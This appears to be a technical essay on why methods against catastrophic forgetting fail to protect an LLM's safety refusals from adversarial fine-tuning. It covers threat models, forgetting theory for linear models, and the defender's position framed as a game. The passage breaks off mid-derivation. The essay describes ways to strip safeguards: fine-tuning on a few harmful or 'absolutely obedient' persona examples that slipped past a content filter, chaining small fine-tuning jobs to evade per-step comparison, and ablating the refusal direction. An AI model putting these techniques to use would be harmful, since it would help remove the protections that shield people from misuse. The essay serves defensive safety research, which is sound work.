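# Why methods against catastrophic forgetting fail against adversarial fine-tuning

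## What forgetting is, and what changes when someone wants the model to forget

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sharp loss of an ability it learned earlier when it is trained on something else. Researchers have studied the problem since the late 1980s, and the field of continual learning has produced several families of methods against it. Some researchers now use those methods to try to keep a language model refusing harmful requests after a customer, or a stranger who has downloaded it, trains it further. Whether the methods can do that depends a good deal on who chooses the new training data and why.

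### Training, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model takes in a text and returns probabilities for the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The loss measures error during training and is high when the model gives a low probability to the text the trainer wanted. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each training step moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this many times. The gradient at each step is computed only from the examples used in that step, so if a weight also matters for something those examples do not cover, the gradient does not reflect it.

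Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, in the same way but on a smaller set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its support conversations so that it answers in the company's style.

Refusals come from fine-tuning too. After pretraining, the first stage of training on enormous amounts of text, a model will continue a request for a bomb recipe much as it continues any other text. Providers therefore train it again before release to favor better answers, such as a refusal when someone asks for a bomb recipe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes the usual methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In RLHF, people compare answers, and providers use those comparisons to train a second model that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.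 DPO skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

This second round of training does not remove what the model learned about bombs. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a routing problem, in which the model already represents harmful content internally and safety training connects those representations to a refusal instead of an answer. Refusal is the protected behaviour, which later training should leave intact.

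### What continual learning tries to prevent

van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define continual learning as incremental learning from a stream of data whose distribution changes over time. People do this well, and neural networks do it badly. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues still supposed that the damage might be mild, because the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise. Even a little training on new data wiped out most of what simple networks had learned, and McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because it was so much worse than anything they knew of in humans.

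A network that forgets the first task in this way has enough capacity for both tasks. The same network learns both when the trainer mixes their examples from the start. It forgets because it is trained on one task after the other, and most work on continual learning aims to get close to the mixed result without doing the mixed training.

Never changing the weights again would prevent forgetting, but the model would then learn nothing new. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) defines stability as the ability to preserve earlier knowledge when new data arrives, and plasticity as the ability to adapt to new tasks. An average score can hide which of the two a method has sacrificed. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network scoring 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed.

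Most of the methods that matter for language models follow one of three ideas. Consolidation estimates which weights were important for the old task and adds a penalty to the loss for changing them; elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known example. Projection removes the part of each update that would, to a first approximation, worsen performance on the old task, and leaves the loss unchanged. Rehearsal stores some old examples, or the old model's outputs on them, and mixes them into the new training data.

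### The discovery of 2023

In October 2023, two groups showed that a small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

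| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" persona | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

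The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20, and the attack on Llama-2 took five gradient steps.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) similarly fine-tuned eight openly released models from five organisations, using 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs and an hour on one graphics processor. They then tested on 200 questions from categories the pairs did not cover. Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had been safety-trained on about 100,000 examples, violated its rules on none of the questions before the fine-tuning and on 99.5% afterwards. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1. That small drop is the worrying result, because it leaves the attacker with a model that is still capable.

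### The case for calling it forgetting

The two lower rows of the table made continual learning relevant because they show damage from Alpaca and Dolly, which nobody had built to do harm. Qi and colleagues suggested that the damage might come from catastrophic forgetting of the safety training or from an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the decline in safety after fine-tuning as forgetting, with safety training as task 1 and the customer's data as task 2. The provider wants a low loss on task 2 while keeping the loss on task 1 about where safety training left it, but ordinary fine-tuning only minimizes the loss on task 2. Framed this way, this is a continual-learning problem with two tasks, and the provider can use existing methods. Alssum and colleagues tried several, and attack success fell compared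 with plain fine-tuning.

A fair amount of evidence supports the analogy. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, treats all training after pretraining as continual learning, since each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established, including safety. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions in all six possible orders. Both models ended with a higher attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with, than they started with. The size of the increase depended on the order of the tasks, as one would expect of forgetting.

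*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of fine-tuning on harmless data. It covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses when asked how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it begins to plan the robbery, but after training on the same number of examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it still refuses. Across the eight models, datasets of general instructions caused most of the increase in compliance, while mathematics and medical questions caused little, except in one model.

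The mathematics result may not be reliable. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in the same Llama model, though less than openly harmful data did. The outcome evidently depends on the details of the training run, and Cao and colleagues themselves found that repeating a run with a different random seed could shift harmful compliance by as much as 26 points.

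Then there is the question of what exactly the model has forgotten. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used the ten persona examples to bring Llama-2's safety score from 100% down to 0%. They then trained the model on ten refusals, and the score came back to about 99%. Ten examples cannot have rebuilt what took some 100,000 to teach, so most of it must still have been there. Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the inside. They fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal states before fine-tuning, and afterwards it still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions when it read the states at the end of the request. What had shifted were the states just before the answer begins. (A classifier of this kind shows that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses it.)

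Forgetting in language models is often a loss of access to knowledge that the weights still hold, and the erosion of refusals fits that description rather well. Zheng and colleagues found this kind of forgetting in a task unrelated to safety. They taught a small model facts about invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, but a short retraining on half of the old questions restored the answers to the other half.

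Guo and colleagues found that the training examples whose gradients conflicted most with those for the old task did about as much damage as the least conflicting examples or a random selection. This counts against the usual account of forgetting, in which that conflict is the cause and removing the most conflicting examples from the customer's data should help. As few as 100 benign examples raised the attack success rate on some models from almost zero to 85.7%, while accuracy on a test of science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on a narrow pathway near the model's output, which almost any training can disturb. The analogy with forgetting still describes what happens, but these results cast some doubt on remedies that work by removing conflict.

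For customers who intend no harm, it seems broadly right to conclude from this evidence that forgetting and safety erosion are the same phenomenon, and that the same tools work against both. Researchers have already used these tools both to preserve safety during later fine-tuning and to preserve general abilities during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does the second, using gradient projection and treating safety as the new task and everything else as the old one.

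### A second task that contradicts the first

Suppose a school fine-tunes a model to be a tutor, using a few thousand friendly exchanges about math and history. (Qi and colleagues also use a school chatbot as an example.) Every answer in the data is helpful and none is a refusal, and after training the model is also more willing to explain how to rob a bank. The school did not intend this and would not want it. A model that tutors well and still refuses such requests would suit everyone, and there is no obvious reason why a single set of weights could not do both.

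Suppose that a fraudster fine-tunes the same model on a hundred requests for letters that trick pensioners out of their bank details, each followed by a well-written letter. Safety training raised the probability that the model refuses such requests, while the fraudster's data raises the probability that it writes the letter. These probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so a model that almost always writes the letter almost never refuses. The fraudster also has little to teach the model, because the knowledge needed to write the letter survived safety training. The new examples only have to get the model to use that knowledge in its answers again.

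Mixing the two tasks from the start prevents ordinary forgetting, but it doesn't help here because no order or proportion of examples can produce a model that both refuses these requests and fulfils them. A method can only determine which of the two behaviors the model keeps. Plasticity, the model's ability to learn new tasks, is also no longer desirable in the same way. Continual-learning methods were built to let the model learn the second task, which the school's provider wants but the fraudster's provider should want to prevent.

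Alssum and colleagues concede part of this. They write that once the customer's data contains harmful samples, forgetting is no longer the only threat, because those samples conflict with what the model learned before. Continual learning also has its own security literature. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), who study image classifiers in *Catastrophic Learning*, note that attackers in that literature manipulate data to bring forgetting back.

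The thesis to be tested is that a benign second task damages the first by accident, whereas a harmful one damages it because someone chose it to contradict the first, and that guarantees against accidental damage do not extend to deliberate damage. The contradiction does not have to be explicit. The ten persona examples in the table contained no harmful requests or answers, and neither OpenAI's content filter nor the GPT-4 grader flagged any of them. They trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to begin its replies by promising to comply, which contradicts the habit of refusing rather than any particular refusal. Qi and colleagues also foresaw attackers searching entirely ordinary data for the sets that do the most damage. Nobody chose Alpaca to cause damage, so the damage measured on it does not limit how much a deliberately chosen dataset could do.

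## State what the attacker controls

Whether a safeguard works depends on who controls the data, the training procedure and the weights. The school with its tutor and the fraudster with the letters to pensioners could both use the same fine-tuning service, and the provider could run the same safeguard on both. But the fraudster could also avoid the provider by downloading a model. The first step in judging a safeguard is therefore to write down who controls what, which security researchers call a threat model.

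There are four main cases. The first three involve hosted fine-tuning, where a customer supplies data while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The customer may be benign, may include harmful examples by accident, or may be hostile. In the fourth case, the weights are open, so anyone can download them and train them in any way.

### What the three methods need

Consolidation needs a copy of the safety-trained weights, an estimate of how much each weight matters for refusals, and an extra term in the loss. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $L_{\text{new}}$ for the loss on the customer's data, the provider minimises

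$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta, \theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $R$ grows as important weights move away from their safety-trained values $\theta_{\text{safe}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Projection needs stored safety examples, or directions computed from them, and code that changes each update before it reaches the weights. Rehearsal needs stored examples too, and code that mixes them into the training data.

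Consolidation, projection and rehearsal all act inside the training loop, and nothing in the finished weights enforces them. An attacker can reduce consolidation to ordinary fine-tuning by setting the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ to zero, and can do the same to projection and rehearsal by deleting the relevant lines of code.

### Customers who supply only data

With a benign customer such as the school, the provider controls everything the methods need. It holds the old weights and the stored examples, writes the loss and runs the training loop. Alssum and colleagues tested the methods in this setting by fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems. After plain fine-tuning, the model complied with 66.0% of harmful requests. Even with no attacker, the consolidation method EWC only reduced this to 44.8%, about two thirds of the unprotected level. A projection method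 called A-GEM reduced it to 0.9%, and dark experience replay, which rehearses stored refusals together with the safe model's original outputs on them, reduced it to 0.5%. The methods lowered mathematical accuracy by at most three points.

When the new data is contaminated by accident, the penalty, the projection and the rehearsal also still run, but part of the data contradicts the old training. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) calls this "imperfect curation" and gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to edit news articles, using a collection that happens to over-represent one political side. In the case of refusals, the school might add posts from an old student forum, a few of which explain how to make fireworks. This case is manageable because nobody picked the posts for the damage they do. The next school's forum will probably resemble the last one's,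 so a provider can learn something about future accidents from an average over past customers.

An attacker may plant harmful text on the web in the hope that innocent customers will train on it. If they do, the attacker has chosen the training examples, so this case belongs with that of a hostile customer when we evaluate a safeguard.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) strictly defines an attacker who controls only data. This attacker can add examples to the training set but cannot change the model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. The provider can therefore still run consolidation, projection and rehearsal as intended. But the attacker controls $L_{\text{new}}$ and can shape it to overcome whatever the provider has added.

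Older experiments on image classifiers show how much that choice is worth. Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, trained a small network with EWC on nine sets of photographs and then added noise to the tenth. The noise came from a two-level optimisation. At the inner level, a simulated victim trains on the noisy photographs to lower its loss, and at the outer level the attacker adjusts the noise to raise the resulting model's loss on the earlier tasks. (The attacker had no data from those tasks, and reconstructed approximate images from the model itself.)

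| Change to the last task's photographs | Average accuracy lost on earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 points |
| Random noise, up to 0.1 per pixel | 5.1 points |
| Chosen noise, up to 0.1 per pixel | 12.6 points |
| Random noise, up to 0.3 per pixel | 12.2 points |
| Chosen noise, up to 0.3 per pixel | 29.1 points |

The attacker had the model's weights, which a customer of a hosted model normally doesn't, but did not know which continual-learning method the victim used. At the smaller noise limit, random noise did no extra damage, while noise the attacker chose more than doubled the forgetting. A stronger penalty helped only slightly and made the network worse overall.

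Two other experiments support this. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, made networks trained with EWC and a similar penalty method forget one old task that the attacker had picked. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) shows the same problem in a form of rehearsal in which a second network generates imitations of the old data. Poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model fail when it appears in an input. All of these experiments used small classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but the difference between random damage and damage chosen by an attacker probably does.

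*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for language models. It tested a simple form of rehearsal that mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. On Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions from the 2023 experiments, rehearsal reduced attack success from 52% to 0%. On 100 openly harmful examples, it reduced attack success only from 63% to 57%, but that run included just three safety examples, and a larger share might have done better.

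An attacker who is assumed to control only the data often controls more in practice. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, a job can start from a model that the customer has already fine-tuned, so the customer can decide the order of tasks. A job also has settings for the number of passes over the data, the batch size and the learning rate, which scales the size of each step. These settings matter for the safeguard. Projection, for instance, relies on an approximation that is good for small steps and poor for large ones, so a provider who uses it should cap the learning rate instead of leaving it to the customer.

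The provider also has defences outside the training loop. Microsoft checks uploaded data for harmful content, and tests the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before making it available. If the data fails, Microsoft tells the customer which categories of harm caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. This is fair to honest customers with messy datasets, but a patient attacker can also use the feedback to revise the data and try again.

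Hosted fine-tuning is becoming harder to get from at least one large provider. OpenAI closed its self-serve platform to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and active customers will no longer be able to create jobs from 6 January 2027.

### Someone who holds the weights

None of the three methods protects a model once an attacker has its weights. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) describes an attacker who controls the data, the objective, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) adds the architecture and how the model produces its answers, and includes stolen weights as well as published ones. Such an attacker will not compute a penalty for forgetting refusals or rehearse them. Even if the provider published its importance estimates and stored examples with the model, the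 attacker could ignore them.

The attacker may even find continual learning useful, because they want to remove refusals while preserving general ability. A model that complies with every request but can no longer write a coherent paragraph is of little use to them. Rehearsal on ordinary conversations would preserve general ability quite well.

Some services share features of both hosted fine-tuning and open weights. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* runs the training on its own computers, but customers write the loss function and the training loop, and can download the trained weights. A safeguard for Tinker should be judged as it would be for open weights, because the customer decides whether training includes a penalty or a projection.

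The defender controls only what is in the weights at release. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a defence so that it may change the model only before the attacker's first step. The paper excludes attackers with the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil one (train a new model on the outputs of the released one). This seems reasonable, since training from scratch doesn't involve the released weights.

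A change made before release can still have an effect. LoX, the method that Perin and colleagues propose, amplifies the most important part of what safety training did to the weights and needs no cooperation afterwards. On the 100 harmful examples it brought attack success down from 63% to 9%. But that is a result against one particular fine-tuning run, and the person who holds the weights can choose another. (A release that keeps some parameters protected would hand part of the control back to the provider.)

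### The safeguard as a game

Continual learning takes the tasks as given. If there are $T$ of them and $L_t$ is the loss on task $t$, the aim is to find weights with a low average loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta).$$

A safeguard has a different aim. Let $d$ be the defence, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacks that the threat model allows, and $\theta_{d,a}$ the weights that result when someone uses attack $a$ against defence $d$. Let $H$ be the harmfulness of a model, set to zero if the model has lost its general ability. The defender then has to solve

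$$\min_{d} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(\theta_{d,a}),$$

while keeping the model useful to honest people. (Without that condition the defender could win by releasing random numbers.)

The average attack success rate across datasets can be far below the maximum. Suppose 1,000 datasets are available for fine-tuning, and 999 of them leave the attack success rate at 1% while the other raises it to 90%. The average is about 1.1%, which a provider might find acceptable if customers picked datasets at random. But an attacker who can find the bad dataset can use it every time and get a 90% success rate.

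The four cases differ in both parts of the formula. As the attacker gains control, $\mathcal{A}$ grows from a few harmful examples to every possible training run, and the defender has fewer choices. A hosted provider chooses the weights and the training procedure, whereas a provider who releases the weights chooses only the weights. A guarantee that holds against everyone who can download a released model would also cover the same model in a hosted service, because a downloader can reproduce any result a hosted customer can produce. A guarantee for the hosted service doesn't extend to the released model.

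The order of moves also matters. Suppose the defender has two possible defences and the attacker has two possible attacks. Each defence limits a different attack to a 5% success rate and lets the other succeed 80% of the time. If both sides choose at the same time, the defender can choose by coin toss, which gives the attacker an expected success rate of 42.5% with either attack. If the attacker sees the chosen defence first, they can pick the attack it doesn't stop and succeed 80% of the time, so choosing at random no longer helps the defender.

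In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses this game to study attackers who try to fool a classifier with altered inputs when the defender discloses whether the classifier has a defence. Releasing weights puts the defender in much the same position. The attacker can run the released model as often as they like, undoing each failed attack and trying another, and the defender cannot respond.

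*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) shows how much a defense's results can depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. One popular way to remove refusals from a downloaded model involves no training. The attacker takes the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then removes that direction from the model's computations. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this attack succeeded on 85% of harmful requests. Planting decoy signals in the weights, so that the attacker would find and remove the wrong direction, reduced success to 1.8%. But success rose to as much as 65% when the attacker could respond to the decoys by measuring again after each removal and removing the next direction too. These attackers did no fine-tuning, so the worst case for an attacker who can also fine-tune is at least as bad.

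The attacker acts after the defender and also decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open models and continued the harmful fine-tuning for three passes over the data. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. A defender can prepare for an attack of 100 steps or 10,000, but must choose the number before the attacker does. This is why *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* distinguishes strong resistance, which no amount of training overcomes, from weak resistance, which only raises the number of steps an attack needs.

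A provider that hosts fine-tuning is better placed to defend its model than one that releases the weights. It never gives the customer the weights, it sees the customer's file before training on it, and it can keep its method secret. A hostile customer can open another account and try again, but the provider can change the safeguard after an attack succeeds.

### Five assumptions to check

The guarantees of continual learning rest on five assumptions, and the four cases differ in which ones hold. The first is joint realizability, which means that one set of weights can do well on all the tasks. The second is that no attacker chooses the order of the tasks. The third is that the weights stay close to where safety training left them, because consolidation and projection rely on approximations that are accurate only near that point. The fourth is that whoever runs the training runs it as designed.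 The fifth is that the old data represents the protected behaviour, whether the provider uses it to estimate importance, compute projections or rehearse. This last assumption can fail even without an attacker, since a few hundred stored refusals may not cover the kind of request that a customer's data affects.

| Assumption | Benign customer | Accidental contamination | Hostile customer, data only | Holder of open weights |
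|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new tasks are compatible | Usually holds | Breaks for the harmful examples | Breaks | Breaks |
| No enemy chooses the order of tasks | Holds | Holds | Breaks if jobs can start from an earlier fine-tuned model | Breaks |
| The weights move only a little | Usually holds | Usually holds | Can break, especially if the customer sets the learning rate and length of training | Breaks whenever the attacker likes |
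| The training procedure is honest | Holds | Holds | Holds | Breaks |
| The old data represents the protected behaviour | Can break by chance | Can break by chance | Breaks if the attacker finds a gap | Makes no difference, since the attacker need not use the old data |

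## Check whether forgetting theory covers the task: order, similarity and compatibility

Two of the five assumptions, that the tasks are compatible and that no adversary chooses their order, can be stated exactly in the mathematics of forgetting. Researchers have done this for linear models, which are about the simplest learners that forget and make it easy to see which conclusion depends on which assumption. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied how much such a model can forget of its earlier tasks when nothing protects them.

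### Learning as repeated projection

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Task $m$ consists of a matrix $X_m$, with one row for each example and one column for each of the $d$ weights, and a list $y_m$ of correct answers. A weight vector $w$ solves the task if $X_m w = y_m$. In an example from Evron and colleagues, engineers can train a self-driving car's pedestrian detector in only one country at a time, and each country is a task. A task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so infinitely many weight vectors solve it. They form a flat surface called the task's solution space.

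The engineers train on each task until the loss is zero and then move on to the next. Gradient descent on a linear model ends at the solution nearest to where it started, so the weights after the $t$-th task are

$$w_t = \arg\min_w \|w - w_{t-1}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_t w = y_t.$$

Geometrically, training projects the old weights orthogonally onto the new task's solution space. This projection is unrelated to the protective method of the same name, which this learner does not use.

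Evron and colleagues make two assumptions about the tasks. They scale the data so that no $X_m$ lengthens a vector, which is only a convenience. They also assume that some weight vector $w^\star$, of length at most 1, solves every task at once. This is joint realizability, and it allows them to write the error that remains after each task as

$$w_t - w^\star = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^\star),$$

where $P_t$ keeps only the part of the error that task $t$'s examples cannot detect. A projection never lengthens a vector, so no task can push the weights further from $w^\star$. The reassuring results that follow all rely on this.

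Forgetting is the average loss on all the tasks so far, measured with the current weights:

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \|X_t w_k - y_t\|^2.$$

Training starts with all weights at zero, where the loss on any task is at most 1. Forgetting close to 1 therefore means the model does about as badly on its old tasks as if it had never seen them.

The linear model is worth studying partly because very wide neural networks behave almost linearly during training. But *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that conclusions about single-layer networks do not carry over directly to deep ones. The linear results are more useful for finding where a guarantee breaks than for predicting how much a language model will forget.

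### Similarity: the two-task case

In this theory, the similarity of two tasks depends on the angles between their inputs, not on the correct answers. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in the first task's inputs and any direction in the second's. Each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already used.

The simplest case has two weights and one example per task. Let the first example be $x_1 = (1, 0)$ with the correct answer 0, and the second $x_2 = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ with the correct answer $\sin\theta$. The weights $(0, 1)$ solve both. Training starts at $(0, 0)$, which happens to solve the first task already. The nearest solution to the second task is $\sin\theta \cdot (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and with those weights the model's output for the first example is $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ instead of 0. Squaring this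 gives the loss on the first task, and the loss on the second is zero, so the average is

$$F(2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta.$$

This reaches its maximum of 1/8 at 45 degrees, which corresponds to a loss of 1/4 on the first task alone, and is only about 0.015 at 10 or 80 degrees. Evron and colleagues prove that 1/8 is also the worst case for tasks with many examples, and that forgetting is zero whatever the answers are if and only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, the second task uses directions that the first does not depend on. At 0 degrees, both tasks cover the same directions, and they must agree because some $w^\star$ solves both.

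Alternating between the two tasks reduces forgetting and changes which angle is worst. After $k$ rounds of training ($k$ even), forgetting is at most $\frac12(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta$. For $k = 10$, the worst angle is about 18 degrees and forgetting is at most 0.02. Nearly identical tasks cause little damage at first, but each round also corrects little of it.

Besides the angle, forgetting depends on how many weights the model has relative to the number of examples. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) studies a second task made by randomly rotating the first task's inputs in a share $\alpha$ of the available dimensions. With far more weights than examples, the worst-case expected loss on the first task is $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$, on a scale where an untrained model's loss can reach 1. This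 peaks at 1/16 when half of the dimensions are rotated. With only as many weights as independent examples, the worst-case expected loss is $2\alpha$, so it is highest when the tasks are least similar.

This is consistent with the 45-degree result because the rotations are random. Two random directions are on average about 45 degrees apart in a plane, but nearly perpendicular in a space of many dimensions. Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in small neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits whose central square of pixels had been shuffled. A network 400 units wide forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across in a 28-pixel-wide image. The peak was less pronounced in much narrower networks.

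The two-task case is probably the most relevant to a hosted service, because each customer normally starts from the same safety-trained model. If the school's tutoring data is compatible with refusing, then under the linear theory the model loses at most a quarter of what it could lose, even at the worst angle and with no safeguard.

### Order: what an enemy can do with compatible tasks

When there are many tasks, their order matters. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, each task's solution space is a line in the plane. If each new task's line is turned by one degree from the previous one, then after 90 further tasks the line is perpendicular to the first. Each step multiplies the squared error by $\cos^2(1°)$, so 97% of it is left at the end. But the error now points in the direction that the first task is most sensitive to, so the loss on the first task has risen from 0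 to 0.97.

The damage comes from turning in small steps. A single turn of 90 degrees would have removed the error altogether, and two turns of 45 degrees would have left a quarter of it. All 91 tasks are compatible, because one $w^\star$ solves them all, and each is nearly identical to the one before.

The average forgetting over this sequence is only about a half, since the later tasks lie closer to the last one. To bring the average close to 1, Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks near the first. For forgetting above 0.9, they use 7,081 tasks within the first 7.4 degrees, followed by 120 across the rest of the quarter turn. With $k$ tasks in the worst order, forgetting comes within a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its maximum.

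An attacker who wants to remove refusals doesn't need the crowding, because only one old task matters. In a hosted service, the attacker could submit a chain of jobs, each starting from the previous job's model. In the 91-task example, no single job raises the loss on the first task by more than 0.02. A provider could easily miss the total increase if it compares each new model only with its predecessor, but would detect it by comparing the new model with the original safety-trained one.

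Evron and colleagues then show that forgetting fades under less harmful task orders. When $T$ tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, forgetting after $k$ rounds is at most the smaller of $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and $T^2d/k$. When each task is drawn at random, expected forgetting after $k$ tasks is at most about $9d/k$. These bounds can take very many tasks to become informative. If we apply the last one to a model with $d = 7$ billion weights, it drops below 1, the level of an untrained model, only after about 63 billion tasks.

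Later work removed the dependence on the number of weights. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) proved that fitting a whole task to convergence is equivalent to a single gradient step on a modified loss. It then used the theory of stochastic gradient descent to obtain a bound proportional to $1/k^{1/4}$ for random orders, even if no task repeats. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) added a form of consolidation that penalises all movement of the weights equally. If the penalty grows on a suitable schedule, the bound improves to one proportional to $1/k$, and no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

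Suppose that $w^\star$ has length 1 and the data is scaled as before. An untrained model can then have an average loss of up to 0.5 (these two papers halve the squared error). Guaranteeing an expected loss of at most 0.1 takes 160,000 tasks under the unpenalised bound and 199 under the bound with the growing penalty.

These results depend heavily on random order. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that always picks the task least similar to the current one. The rule isn't designed to cause harm, and in the paper's experiments it reduced the average loss faster than random order did. Yet the paper proves that a single pass in this order can fail catastrophically, even when all the tasks are compatible.

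| Order of compatible tasks | Training | How forgetting or average loss behaves after $k$ tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst order, no repeats | No protection | Can come within a multiple of $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the maximum | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Fixed cycle of $T$ tasks | No protection | At most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ and at most $T^2d/k$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| Random | No protection | At most about $9d/k$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
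| Random | No protection | At most a multiple of $1/k^{1/4}$, since improved to $1/\sqrt{k}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2025; Tsipory and colleagues |
| Random | Growing penalty on movement | At most a multiple of $1/k$ | Levinstein and colleagues |
| Least similar task next, no repeats | No protection | Can fail catastrophically | Tsipory and colleagues |
| Least similar task next, with repeats | No protection | At most a multiple of $1/k^{1/3}$ | Tsipory and colleagues |

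Levinstein and colleagues call random order "a natural model of non-adversarial task sequences". That description is fair, but it means the result doesn't cover attackers, who don't order tasks at random. The random-order bounds also apply only to the average loss across tasks, and an average loss of 0.1 over five tasks could mean that the model has completely lost one of them, such as refusal.

Many standard benchmarks for continual learning generate their tasks at random. In their 2025 paper, Evron and colleagues warn that the random order can itself prevent forgetting in long sequences, which makes it harder to tell what the tested method contributed. They add that real tasks often change gradually. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment is a better model for studying the effect of order because it tests all six orders of three tasks, though an attacker could choose from many more than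 six sequences.

### Compatibility: the same inputs with opposite answers

The attacker in the chain of jobs took some trouble to stay within joint realizability. The fraudster with the letters to pensioners has no reason to. The linear version of the fraudster's dataset is easy to write down. Take the first task's inputs $X$ and reverse all the answers, so that the first task asks for $Xw = y$ and the second for $Xw = -y$. If $w$ solves the second task, its loss on the first is

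$$\|Xw - y\|^2 = \|-y - y\|^2 = 4\|y\|^2.$$

This line holds however the learner arrived at $w$, whether by consolidation, projection, rehearsal or a method nobody has invented yet. It also holds for nonlinear models, since the outputs of any model can replace $Xw$. An untrained model, which outputs zero, has a loss of $\|y\|^2$ on the first task, and a model that has fully learned the second task has four times that loss. With the data scaled as before, the loss can reach 4, whereas the worst compatible second task could only raise it to 1/4.

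A method can refuse to learn the second task completely, but then it has to give up a corresponding amount of that task. By the triangle inequality,

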